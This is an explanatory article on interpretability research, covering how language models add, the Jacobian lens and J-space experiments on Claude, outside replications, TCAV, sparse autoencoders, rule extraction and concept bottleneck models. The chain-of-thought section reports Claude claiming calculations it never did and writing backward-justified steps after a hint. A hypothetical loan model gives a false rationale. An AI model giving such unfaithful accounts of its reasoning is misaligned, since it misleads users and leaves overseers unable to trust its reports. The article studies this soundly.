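|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Neighbouring numbers on the largest circle are only 3.6 degrees apart. That circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but Goodfire suspects that it can't. If so, the smaller circles would separate 95 from 94 and 96. This is similar to the rough and exact paths in Claude, although the two teams studied different models with different methods.

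Llama uses the same mechanism for dates. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Goodfire's researchers could change the month in the model's answer by moving the sum around the circles, but they had to make the circles many times stronger than normal. They describe their account as compelling but incomplete.

Few people would recognise any of this as a way to add. If Llama described its method faithfully, a typical user would probably find that less convincing than the story about carrying.

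### Finding what a model is ready to put into words

For a model's explanations to come from its own workings, they would have to draw on internal states that it can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in several newer Claude models with a tool they call the *Jacobian lens*.

At each layer, a model has a vector *h* for each word or word fragment in the text. A small change to *h* passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vector, which the model uses to score every possible next word. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. It gives the amount by which each number in the final vector changes when one number in *h* changes slightly. The researchers calculated this table for 1,000 prompts, including effects on later words, and took the average, *J*. The lens then gives every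 word in the model's vocabulary a score:

scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here W is the model's own table for turning a final vector into word scores, and "norm" rescales the vector first.

Suppose one pattern makes the word "spider" more likely in all sorts of texts, while another does so only in a particular quiz where "spider" is the answer. Averaging keeps the first effect and nearly removes the second, so the lens picks out what a model tends to mention if the occasion arises.

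For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

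About 25 of these word directions are noticeably active at any one place in the text. Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the activity these directions account for. It never made up more than 10% of the variance, which measures how much the numbers vary. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer on the website Hugging Face, points out that this doesn't mean 10% of the network's dimensions or information.

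The J-space part of a concept's vector is small, but it has a large influence on what a model reports. The researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before Claude answered, they replaced either the J-space part of the concept's vector or the rest with the matching part of another concept's vector. The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the variance, but replacing it put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

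In another experiment, they told the model that they might have planted a thought in it and asked what the thought was. While the model processed the question, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning". The model named the planted word in most trials. A language model's statements about itself can therefore depend on its internal state and aren't always imitations of what people write.

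### What carries on without the J-space

To see what else depends on these representations, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers. They left out the directions for words the model was about to output, since suppressing those would have directly disrupted its answers.

| Little change, even under heavy suppression | Much worse |
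|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions with an unspoken step |
| Finding the answer in a given passage | Trivia questions without options |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Summaries and sonnets |

On the tasks in the right-hand column, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the normal level of Haiku 4.5. With the heaviest suppression, it failed almost all the questions with an unspoken step. It could still write fluently, and most of its predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

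The researchers think the J-space is needed for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing, though they admit they can't predict which group a new task will belong to. Calling a task "automatic" because the model can still do it when the J-space is suppressed doesn't explain why the model can still do it.

In a more specific experiment that is easier to interpret, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish.

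Similarly, Claude can break lines of text at a fixed width without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

So a model can use information through one route and report it through another, and the report can be wrong even when the behaviour is right. This would explain a model that adds correctly but describes its method incorrectly. The researchers didn't test that explanation, though, and their results for numbers are hard to interpret because swapping number words often didn't change the model's answers. The researchers suggest that either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or the lens represents these numbers badly.

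### Responses from outside Anthropic

Anthropic published invited responses from several researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The contributors include the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind the paper's title. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run without awareness. A small amount of information enters a "global workspace", where all these processes can use it, including those that produce speech.

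Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space resembles such a workspace, but they note that the brain uses loops to keep information in its workspace active, while a language model's layers run once from first to last for each word. They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

They compare Claude's account of addition with the choice-blindness experiments, in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. In their view, people can introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking. They think the J-space may have a similar limit, but say this "isn't yet sufficiently documented".

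Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, agree that some representations are especially available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so it would tend to find influential directions even if they worked by unrelated mechanisms.

The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that the lens gives only a list. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the model relates them, which is the binding problem again.

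The most useful response is from Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally. He and two junior researchers repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced several results, some only weakly, but could not reproduce those for arithmetic and poetry. Nanda thinks his team may have made mistakes or Qwen may be less capable.

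He also found a simpler explanation for some of the exchanges in Qwen. In a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, for example, the vectors for "France" and "Paris" may be similar. Replacing "France" then partly replaces "Paris" too, so the answer can change even if the model never used France as a step. In Qwen, replacing the answer directly always worked better than replacing the supposed step. In Claude, replacing the step took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer, as expected if Claude works out the step first. The evidence for unspoken steps is therefore good for Claude but weaker for language models in general.

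*J-Space* tried the lens on Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model from Google. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34. *J-Space* used a single prompt and read the words without swapping them.

### An explanation learned from other people

Claude's reply about carrying resembles the reasons the shoppers gave for choosing stockings, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to shared theories about behaviour. Anyone who learned arithmetic at school could have guessed the reply without seeing inside the model, so it isn't evidence that the model can observe its own calculation.

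Common theories about people are likely to be a worse guide to how a language model reaches an answer than to how a person does. A person who learned at school to carry the 1 probably does carry it when she adds, and she may remember doing so. Claude's explanation of how it adds comes from text about pupils who were taught that method, but Claude learned to add in another way.

This could matter more outside arithmetic. Suppose a bank used a language model to assess loan applications and asked it to explain its decisions. The model has presumably read many explanations by loan officers, so it could write a convincing one that cited an applicant's income, even if it had based its decision on her postcode.

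Researchers can test a model's reports far more thoroughly than a person's. They can plant the word "lightning" in a model and count how often the model reports it, which they couldn't do with a shopper. They also have no complete record of the steps behind a shopper's choice, whereas every number in a model's computation is available, even if most of them are still hard to interpret.

### A falsehood or a description at another level

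One could defend Claude's reply as a higher-level description of the calculation. A programmer can truthfully say that a program carries a 1, although the chip only switches voltages. Nearly all explanations leave out some of the underlying mechanism, including explanations in terms of circles or features.

But the programmer's statement is true because something stored in the computer functions as the 1, and changing it would change the tens digit. A high-level description makes claims about how the parts of a process affect each other, and these claims can be false.

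The reply contains several claims of this kind. The model did add 36 and 59, and it did combine the 6 and the 9, although the trace shows "ends in 5" rather than 15. The claim that it carried a 1 and then added the tens is the doubtful one, because carrying requires the tens digit to depend on whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more.

A small change to the *Polymer* experiment could test this. In the sum 36 + 59, researchers could replace the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 1 plus ends in 2", and leave the rough path alone. The two accounts predict different answers:

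- **Carrying:** The ones now make 3, so there is nothing to carry. The tens are 3 + 5 = 8, and the answer is 83.
- **Two paths:** The sum is still near 92 but now ends in 3, so the answer is 93.

The original experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts. It replaced 6 + 9 with 9 + 9. Both 15 and 18 carry a 1, so both accounts predict that only the last digit will change. Claude's reply would be a fair higher-level description of how the model got its answer if the new test gave 83, but a false one if it gave 93.

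The two methods would also lead to different mistakes. Someone who uses the school method typically goes wrong by forgetting the carried 1, which makes the answer 10 too low. With two paths, a poor estimate could make the answer 10 too low or 10 too high, even in a sum with nothing to carry, such as 32 + 54. A user who believed the model's explanation would look for errors in sums that need carrying and could miss errors in the others.

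The reply could still be useful as a justification. It proves that 95 is correct, and a pupil could learn from it, much as doctors could learn from the medical reasons that Clancey added to MYCIN's rules. If "how did you get that?" means "how does one get that?", Claude answered well. But it answered in the first person and the past tense, as if reporting what it had done.

A model's explanation may give the right intermediate results even if the model computes them in an unfamiliar way. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers, the order in which a person would work them out. If the model explained that it first got 21 and then doubled it, this would match the trace, whether it found the 21 by carrying, by estimating or by going round circles. Perhaps models can report their intermediate results more accurately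 than how they get from one to the next. This is a guess from very few examples, and the arithmetic result is one of those that Nanda's team couldn't reproduce.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained the sum after answering it, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called *chain of thought*. The text a model has written becomes input for what it writes next, so these steps can become part of the calculation.

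A language model's explanation of its answer doesn't always match how it reached that answer. Anthropic describes three cases in which it traced Claude's internal computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote out the steps, and the researchers found features for the square root of 64 inside the model, which matched the written reasoning. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

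The cosine case is less certain than the others because the tracing method could have missed a calculation. The case with the hint is stronger evidence of unfaithful reasoning because the researchers found a path from the hint to the steps. But these are selected examples from 2025 and don't show how often either problem occurs.

The suppression experiments from 2026 provide some evidence that written steps can help a model reach its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Suppressing the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers think the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This makes sense, because the model can still read a written 42 after the internal one has gone. However, they didn't test whether any particular written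 step affected the answer, so some of the steps could still have been unnecessary.

Nanda expects written reasoning to be most informative on hard problems. A model can do only a limited number of steps between one word and the next, so if a problem needs more, it has to write down intermediate results. As models improve, they can do more steps without writing them down, so he doesn't think people will always be able to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

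A direct test of whether a model uses its written steps would be to change one and let the model continue. Suppose the model has written that 4 + 17 = 21 and that 21 × 2 = 42, and still has to add 7. A researcher changes the 42 to 44. If the model answers 51, the written step determined the answer. If it answers 49, it may have computed the answer without using the written step, or it may have detected the error and corrected it. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to look inside the model for a representation of 42.

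## Translating a trained network into named concepts and rules

A language model can at least offer an explanation of its own answer. A network that only labels photographs or scores loan applications can't do that, so researchers have to describe it from outside. Several methods do this without changing the trained network:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors | Examples of a concept, such as striped things, and random examples | A score for how the concept affects a class, such as "zebra" |
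| Sparse autoencoders | The network's activations on a great many inputs | A long list of features, which someone then has to name |
| Rule extraction | The network's outputs for many inputs | If-then rules that give nearly the same outputs |
| Concept induction | Tagged inputs and one unit's activations | A logical description of the inputs that activate the unit |
| Symbolic interface | The user's own concepts and a question such as "why not go left?" | A condition that the user's alternative would break, or its cost |

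All of these produce something a person can read. They differ in how well they show that the network uses the concepts they name.

### A direction for "striped"

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed collecting photographs of striped things and random photographs, running them through the network, and recording the activations at one layer as a vector for each photograph. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of vectors. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the *concept activation vector* for "striped".

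The next step is to check whether moving along this direction makes the network more confident that it sees a zebra. For each zebra photograph, the researcher calculates

sensitivity = g · v

where v is the concept vector and g, the gradient, lists how fast the zebra score rises as each activation increases. The *TCAV score* (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. Here is a made-up example for a layer with only two numbers, where v is [0.6, 0.8]:

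| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2, 1] | 2.00 |
| 2 | [0.5, 1] | 1.10 |
| 3 | [1, −0.7] | 0.04 |
| 4 | [−1, 0.2] | −0.44 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score doesn't depend on their size, so photograph 3 counts as much as photograph 1.

Even a random set of photographs gives a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and reject the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value expected by chance. In one layer, this test eliminated "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras.

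Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines. Others revealed biases. For example, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then removed the captions to see which networks could still recognise the pictures. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but they relied on the captions to varying degrees for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched both results.

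They also showed 50 people saliency maps from two of these networks and asked how much the picture and the caption had mattered. People correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is a bad result for explanations that point to parts of the input, although nobody tested whether people would interpret TCAV scores correctly.

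TCAV helped to explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases one level too high. The TCAV score for aneurysms was fairly high for the mild grade, although aneurysms are a sign of the next grade. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give aneurysms less weight.

### When the direction contains something else

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same concept and network may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, because each run uses different random photographs. In the example above, turning the concept vector by 3.5 degrees, to [0.55, 0.835], changes the sensitivity of photograph 3 to −0.03, which lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.5.

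They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the variance of the concept vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Using four times as many examples therefore halves the typical error. But the variance of the TCAV score may not fall in the same way. If a photograph's true sensitivity is zero, whether it is measured as positive depends on chance, however many examples the researcher uses. Averaging the scores from several runs does reduce this variation.

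The choice of layer also matters. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested "striped" in a widely used image network. In a late layer, the test suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, but in earlier layers it suggested that they had no effect. The classifiers could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested, so the concept wasn't missing from the earlier ones. Layers disagreed completely for only 2.1% of the concept-class pairs in this network, but 14% of the pairs had a consistency score of 0.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. *GCAV* (2025) reports a layer of another network in which every concept tested scored highly for "zebra".

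A concept vector can also pick up a second concept that often occurs with the first. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images of simple shapes in which the only red shapes were triangles. For the class "striped triangles", "red" got a high score along with "striped" and "triangle". But the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, whatever their colour, so it probably wasn't using red. The vector for "red" had become similar to the one for "triangle".

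Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found a similar problem in skin-cancer networks. They tested a network trained without any images of a microscope lens artifact, using photographs in which the lens often appeared with melanoma. A linear probe assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance, although the network couldn't have learned to rely on it. A probe can predict the lens from the network's evidence of melanoma, because the two are correlated in the test photographs.

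Their alternative, ICON, analyzes all the concepts and the diagnosis together. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, assigns shared variation to the strongest contributor, and reports how much remains unexplained. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the unseen lens. That share rose to 43% for networks trained on photographs with the lens in up to 90% of melanoma cases.

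ICON is still far from exact. In simulations with a known right answer, its error in two inner layers was 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). The best alternatives had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. ICON measures what a layer contains, so it doesn't directly test what would happen if a concept were absent.

Unlike a linear probe, TCAV tests for an effect on the output, but it does so by taking a tiny step along a direction that may contain another concept. Removing the captions gave better evidence because it changed the pictures themselves. A researcher who gets a high score for "striped" could likewise edit the stripes out of some zebra photographs and run the network again.

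### Splitting activations into features

Researchers can test a concept vector only for a concept they have already thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* instead produces a list of candidate concepts from the network's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the aim as separating a network's mixed activations into features people can interpret.

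The autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. Its first half converts an activation vector into strengths for a much longer list of features. The list is longer because the network stores more concepts in a vector than the vector has numbers, which is called superposition. The second half rebuilds the original vector as closely as possible by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training also keeps most strengths at zero, so each input activates only a few features.

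The earlier toy vectors show how this can go wrong. An autoencoder that has learned the directions for "dogs", "jump" and "cats" can rebuild the vector for "dogs jump" in the two ways seen earlier:

- 1.00 × "dogs" + 1.00 × "jump", with a total strength of 2.00
- 1.70 × "cats" + 0.08 × "jump", with a total strength of 1.78

A common way to keep features rare is to penalise their total strength, but here that favours the wrong answer. Such coincidences are less likely with longer vectors, though the most compact description is not always the one the network uses. Another design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. It wouldn't distinguish between the two answers here, because both use two features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) treats the fixed number itself as a source of unreliability.

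The features come without names. To name one, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. A typical automatic check gives the name to another language model, which has to predict which new texts will activate the feature. A name that predicts well describes when the feature is active. To show that the network uses the feature, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude's last-digit features. (They used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder.)

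### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team that Nanda leads, which had worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), published a post called "Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research". Downstream tasks are practical uses of the features, as opposed to just reading the list. The team was moving its effort away from SAEs to other work.

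Two papers from the same year also gave reasons to doubt that the features are the network's own units. According to one, autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so two researchers could give different lists for the same network without either making a mistake. In the other, Nanda and his co-authors argue that the features are not "canonical units of analysis". For example, one autoencoder might have a single feature for punctuation while a larger one has separate features for commas and full stops, and there may be no fact about the network that makes either list the right one.

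*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a large improvement in stability but describes the result as "still far from perfect" in realistic settings. It also cautions users against overstating the method's reliability.

The names are also hard to evaluate. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automatic naming scores to choices in the scoring procedure. If so, a feature may score higher only because its test was more favourable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a paper which found that the automatic scores do not distinguish trained language models from ones with random weights.

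A random model has learned nothing about dogs, but its activations still depend on which words it receives. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature that is active whenever "dog" appears in the text. The name "dog" would be accurate and score well, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned the concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) focuses on random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether the standard tests can be trusted.

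These criticisms mainly weaken the claim that a sparse autoencoder provides an inventory of the concepts a network represents. They matter less for experiments that change a feature and observe the effect. Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge direction made Claude keep mentioning the bridge, even if another autoencoder would have divided the concept differently. A feature's name is best treated as a hypothesis. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, a simpler tool such as a linear probe may be enough.

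### Rules that imitate a network

*Rule extraction* describes how the network behaves, without examining individual activations. In its simplest form, a researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the outputs, and trains a decision tree or a list of if-then rules to give the same outputs. Because the researcher fits the rules to the network's answers rather than the correct ones, the rules should reproduce the network's mistakes too.

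Some stand-ins for the network, such as LIME, are valid only near one input. Sawant and Krejčí describe how LIME makes small changes to that input, records the network's outputs, and fits a weighted sum to them. They warn that LIME can mislead when the input features are correlated.

The usual measure of a stand-in is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it matches the network. Suppose a bank's network refuses everyone from the north of a city and accepts everyone else. A researcher extracts the rule "refuse if income is below £30,000" and tests it on 100 applicants:

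| | Income below £30,000 | Income £30,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the north | 38 | 2 |
| Lives elsewhere | 3 | 57 |

The network and the rule both refuse the 38 poorer northerners and accept the 57 richer people from elsewhere. Their decisions match for 95 of the 100 applicants, so the rule has a fidelity of 95%, although the network does not use income. The rule matches the network this closely only because most northerners in this group have low incomes.

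The five disagreements are a clue, but a researcher might dismiss them as noise. She would learn more by changing the applications. If she raises the income of each of the 38 poorer northerners to £40,000, the rule accepts them all but the network still refuses them. She could also construct 100 applications, with 25 in each cell of the table, so that income and address are unrelated. The rule's fidelity to the network then falls to 50%.

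A real network might behave strangely on combinations that were rare in its training data, so such tests need realistic applications. A fidelity figure still means little without a description of the cases used to measure it. The rule is good enough to predict how many similar applicants the bank will refuse next month, but it is useless as advice to an applicant, who would respond by trying to raise her income.

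This kind of accidental agreement is plausible. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) mentions a model that classified 49% of plant photographs correctly from only eight background pixels in each, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. If backgrounds are that informative, a rule about leaves could match the output of a network that was partly using the table beneath them.

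MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying its rules, so printing those rules was a faithful explanation. The bank's network reached its decisions without using the income rule extracted from it, but readers can't tell this from the rule's form, because an extracted rule can look just like one of MYCIN's.

### Logical descriptions of single units

*Concept induction* looks for a logical description of the inputs that activate one unit. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, applied it to networks that recognise musical genres and instruments. They cut the recordings into three-second clips and tagged them based on acoustic measurements. They tagged a clip "Bright" if its average frequency was in the top quarter, "Dark" if it was in the bottom quarter, and neither if it was in between.

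For each of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, the clips that produced at least 60% of its maximum activation count as positive examples, and those that produced at most 20% count as negative. A program then searches for a combination of tags that fits the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. A small invented case looks like this:

| Clip | Tags | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright, Soft | strongly active |
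| 2 | Bright, Loud | strongly active |
| 3 | Bright, Rich | barely active |
| 4 | Dark, Soft | barely active |

"Bright" fits both positive clips but also clip 3. "Bright and not Rich" fits all four, and it is the description the program found for one of the real units. ("Rich" means that the sound is spread over a wide range of frequencies.)

Das and Hitzler then tested the descriptions on new recordings. They first kept a description if at least half the matching clips strongly activated the unit. This test used only ten clips per unit, so a description could pass with five. They then compared activations for matching and non-matching clips in another set. Seven of the 32 units in the genre network passed both tests, as did nine of the 32 in the instrument network.

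Most units therefore had no confirmed description, even though the task was favourable. The networks' inputs were the same acoustic measurements that the researchers used to make the tags, so the networks didn't have to discover brightness in the raw sound. Two of the confirmed genre units also shared the description "Pure and Soft", which can't explain any difference between them.

Dalal and colleagues used the same approach on networks that classify photographs of crops. They described patches of the photographs by properties such as texture and edges, and confirmed 13,164 of 48,013 pairings between a unit and a property (27.4%). The share confirmed averaged 40.2% in the middle layers but only 12.0% in the deep ones, perhaps because deeper units respond to things that simple texture measurements don't capture.

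Neither study shows that a described unit affects the network's decisions. A unit may respond reliably to soft sounds while the later calculation gives it almost no weight. Researchers could test this by switching the unit off and seeing whether the score for "jazz" changes. Dalal and colleagues have some evidence that what a unit responds to and whether the network uses it are separate questions. Earlier tests had shown how well networks could classify each crop from background patches alone. The cassava photographs, which had a strong background bias, gave the lowest share of confirmed descriptions (19.2%), and the moderately biased sugarcane photographs gave the highest (40.5%).

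### Answering "why not?" in the user's words

In all these methods, the researcher chooses the vocabulary or names the results afterwards. In the symbolic interface that Kambhampati and colleagues propose, the concepts come instead from the people who will receive the explanation. The system learns a classifier for each concept from positive and negative examples, but still makes its decisions using its own internal representations. Each classifier has to match how users apply the word. Existing image-recognition tools may be enough for everyday objects such as ladders, because people largely agree on what counts as one, but specialised terms need new examples.

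Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built such a system and tested it on games, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character has to reach a key. The program's plan is to climb down, jump over a skull and walk to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user might propose two alternatives:

- **Walk left instead of jumping.** The system replies that moving left fails because it requires "skull not on left", which is false here.
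- **Attack the skull, then walk on.** The system replies that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. (The researchers added the attack for this example.)

To find the missing condition, the system starts with every concept that is false in the state where the move failed. These might be "skull not on left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". It then tries moving left in many nearby states of the game. If the move works when the character is not on a ladder, being on a ladder can't be a requirement, so the system crosses it off. If it crosses off every concept, the user's vocabulary has no concept for the missing condition.

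To explain an action's cost, the system looks for a small set of concepts that are true at that point and takes the lowest cost it has observed for the action when they hold. This is why the answer gives the cost as "at least" that amount. The answer would be wrong if the action had a lower cost in a case the system didn't sample.

The classifiers make mistakes, so one contrary observation is not enough to rule out a concept. The system instead gives each concept a probability and updates it after every sample. Suppose a concept starts at 50%, and the system finds it present in five states where the move works. If the concept is present in half of all states, five such observations are unlikely to be chance, and the probability rises to about 97%. If it is present in 99% of all states, the same observations are little evidence, and the probability rises only to about 51%.

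Now suppose the classifier is right 99% of the time, and in a sixth state it reports that the concept is missing. For the concept that is present in half of all states, the probability falls to about 38%. With a perfect classifier, it would have fallen to zero. Sreedharan and colleagues drop a concept only when its probability falls below 1%.

In their experiments, the classifiers were over 99% accurate and the system found the right condition or cost every time. Its confidence was lowest, at 0.511, for a condition that was almost always true, but it still ranked that condition first because it had eliminated all the others after about 100 samples. The researchers treated the concepts as independent to simplify the calculation, so two concepts that usually occur together could be harder to tell apart. The system also names only one missing condition, even if there are several.

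The explanation is faithful in a limited sense. The system tests "skull not on left" against the program's model of the game, so it correctly reports why the alternative would fail in that model. But the explanation doesn't show that the program used the concept of a skull when it chose to jump. Like the medical reasons that Clancey added to MYCIN's rules, it justifies a decision without describing how the program made it, though here the system can check the justification by running the game.

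People found these answers useful. Of 20 students, 19 preferred being told the missing condition to a shorter message that only identified the failed move. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the answer with concepts to a list of each step's cost. These results suggest that people do not simply prefer short explanations.

Another experiment compared verbal explanations with saliency maps. Students solved a puzzle in which they could push a box only after turning on a switch. They saw an explanation whenever they made an invalid move. The 23 who got the missing condition in words needed 44 seconds on average, while the 25 who got a saliency map needed 134 seconds (p = 0.021). Every map highlighted the switch. The researchers had discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those students didn't report looking at the explanation. The verbal explanation also contained more information, because it identified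 the switch as a requirement, while the map only marked it as a place an AI would attend to. A fairer comparison would have used an image of the switch in its "on" position next to a successful push.

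## Models built to decide through named concepts

A researcher who extracts rules or concept vectors from a finished network still has to show that the network uses them. The alternative is to build a network that must compute its answer from named concepts. The explanation is then part of the computation, as it was in MYCIN. However, someone has to choose the concepts and usually label examples of them, and the network's score for a concept may not measure what the concept's name suggests.

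### Concepts first, then the answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea in a form that suits modern networks. A *concept bottleneck model* has two parts. A concept network, g, turns the input x into one score for each concept, and a final stage, f, computes the answer from those scores alone:

answer = f(g(x))

An engineer can turn an ordinary network into this kind of model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then training each unit to predict its concept. The training examples must be labeled with both the concepts and the answers, but new inputs need no labels.

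Koh and colleagues tried three ways of training the two parts. *Joint* training adjusts both at once to reduce the total

loss = L_answer + λ(L_1 + L_2 + … + L_k)

where L_answer measures the error in the answer, L_1 to L_k measure the errors in the k concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. Suppose the photograph shows a marsh wren, which has a white eyebrow and a streaked back. The model gives the eyebrow a score of 0.1, the streaked back 0.7 and the species "marsh wren" a probability of 38% (these numbers are made up). A common measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the truth, which is 0.97 for the species, 2.30 for the eyebrow and 0.36 for the back. If λ is 1, the loss is 3.63 and most of it comes from the concepts. If λ is 0.01, the loss is 1.00 and the concepts contribute only 0.03, so training has little reason to correct them.

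*Sequential* training finishes the concept network first, then trains the final stage on its scores. *Independent* training trains the final stage on the human labels instead, so that stage receives the network's scores only when the model is in use.

The researchers tested these models on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They also tested them on knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs to grade arthritis on a four-level scale.

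| Model | Wrong bird species | Typical x-ray error, in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points.

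### Correcting one concept

For the birds, the final stage was just a weighted sum for each species. With only two species and two concepts, it might be

score = 4 × eyebrow + 3 × streaked back − 3

where a positive score means "marsh wren" and a negative one "house wren". The photograph above gives 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.7 − 3 = −0.5, so the model answers "house wren". A birdwatcher looks at the concept scores, sees that the model has missed the eyebrow, and changes 0.1 to 1. The score becomes 4 + 2.1 − 3 = 3.1, and the probability of a marsh wren rises from 38% to 96%. She didn't need to know which species has a white eyebrow.

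Koh and colleagues call such a change an *intervention*. It also lets anyone test an explanation of the model's answer. The model answered "house wren" because it failed to detect the eyebrow, and when the eyebrow is marked as present, it answers "marsh wren". This explains the model's answer, not what makes a bird a marsh wren.

Correcting just two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. But the researchers simulated the corrections by copying labels from the dataset, which assumes a person who makes no mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares perfect corrections with less reliable ones, in a task about robots. These are the results for a concept bottleneck model in two of its tests:

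| Corrections to uncertain concepts | Accuracy, one test | Accuracy, another test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| Up to one, perfect | 91.8% | 83.5% |
| All, perfect | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| Up to one, "expert" | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| All, "expert" | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| All, by a language model | 83.6% | 80.3% |

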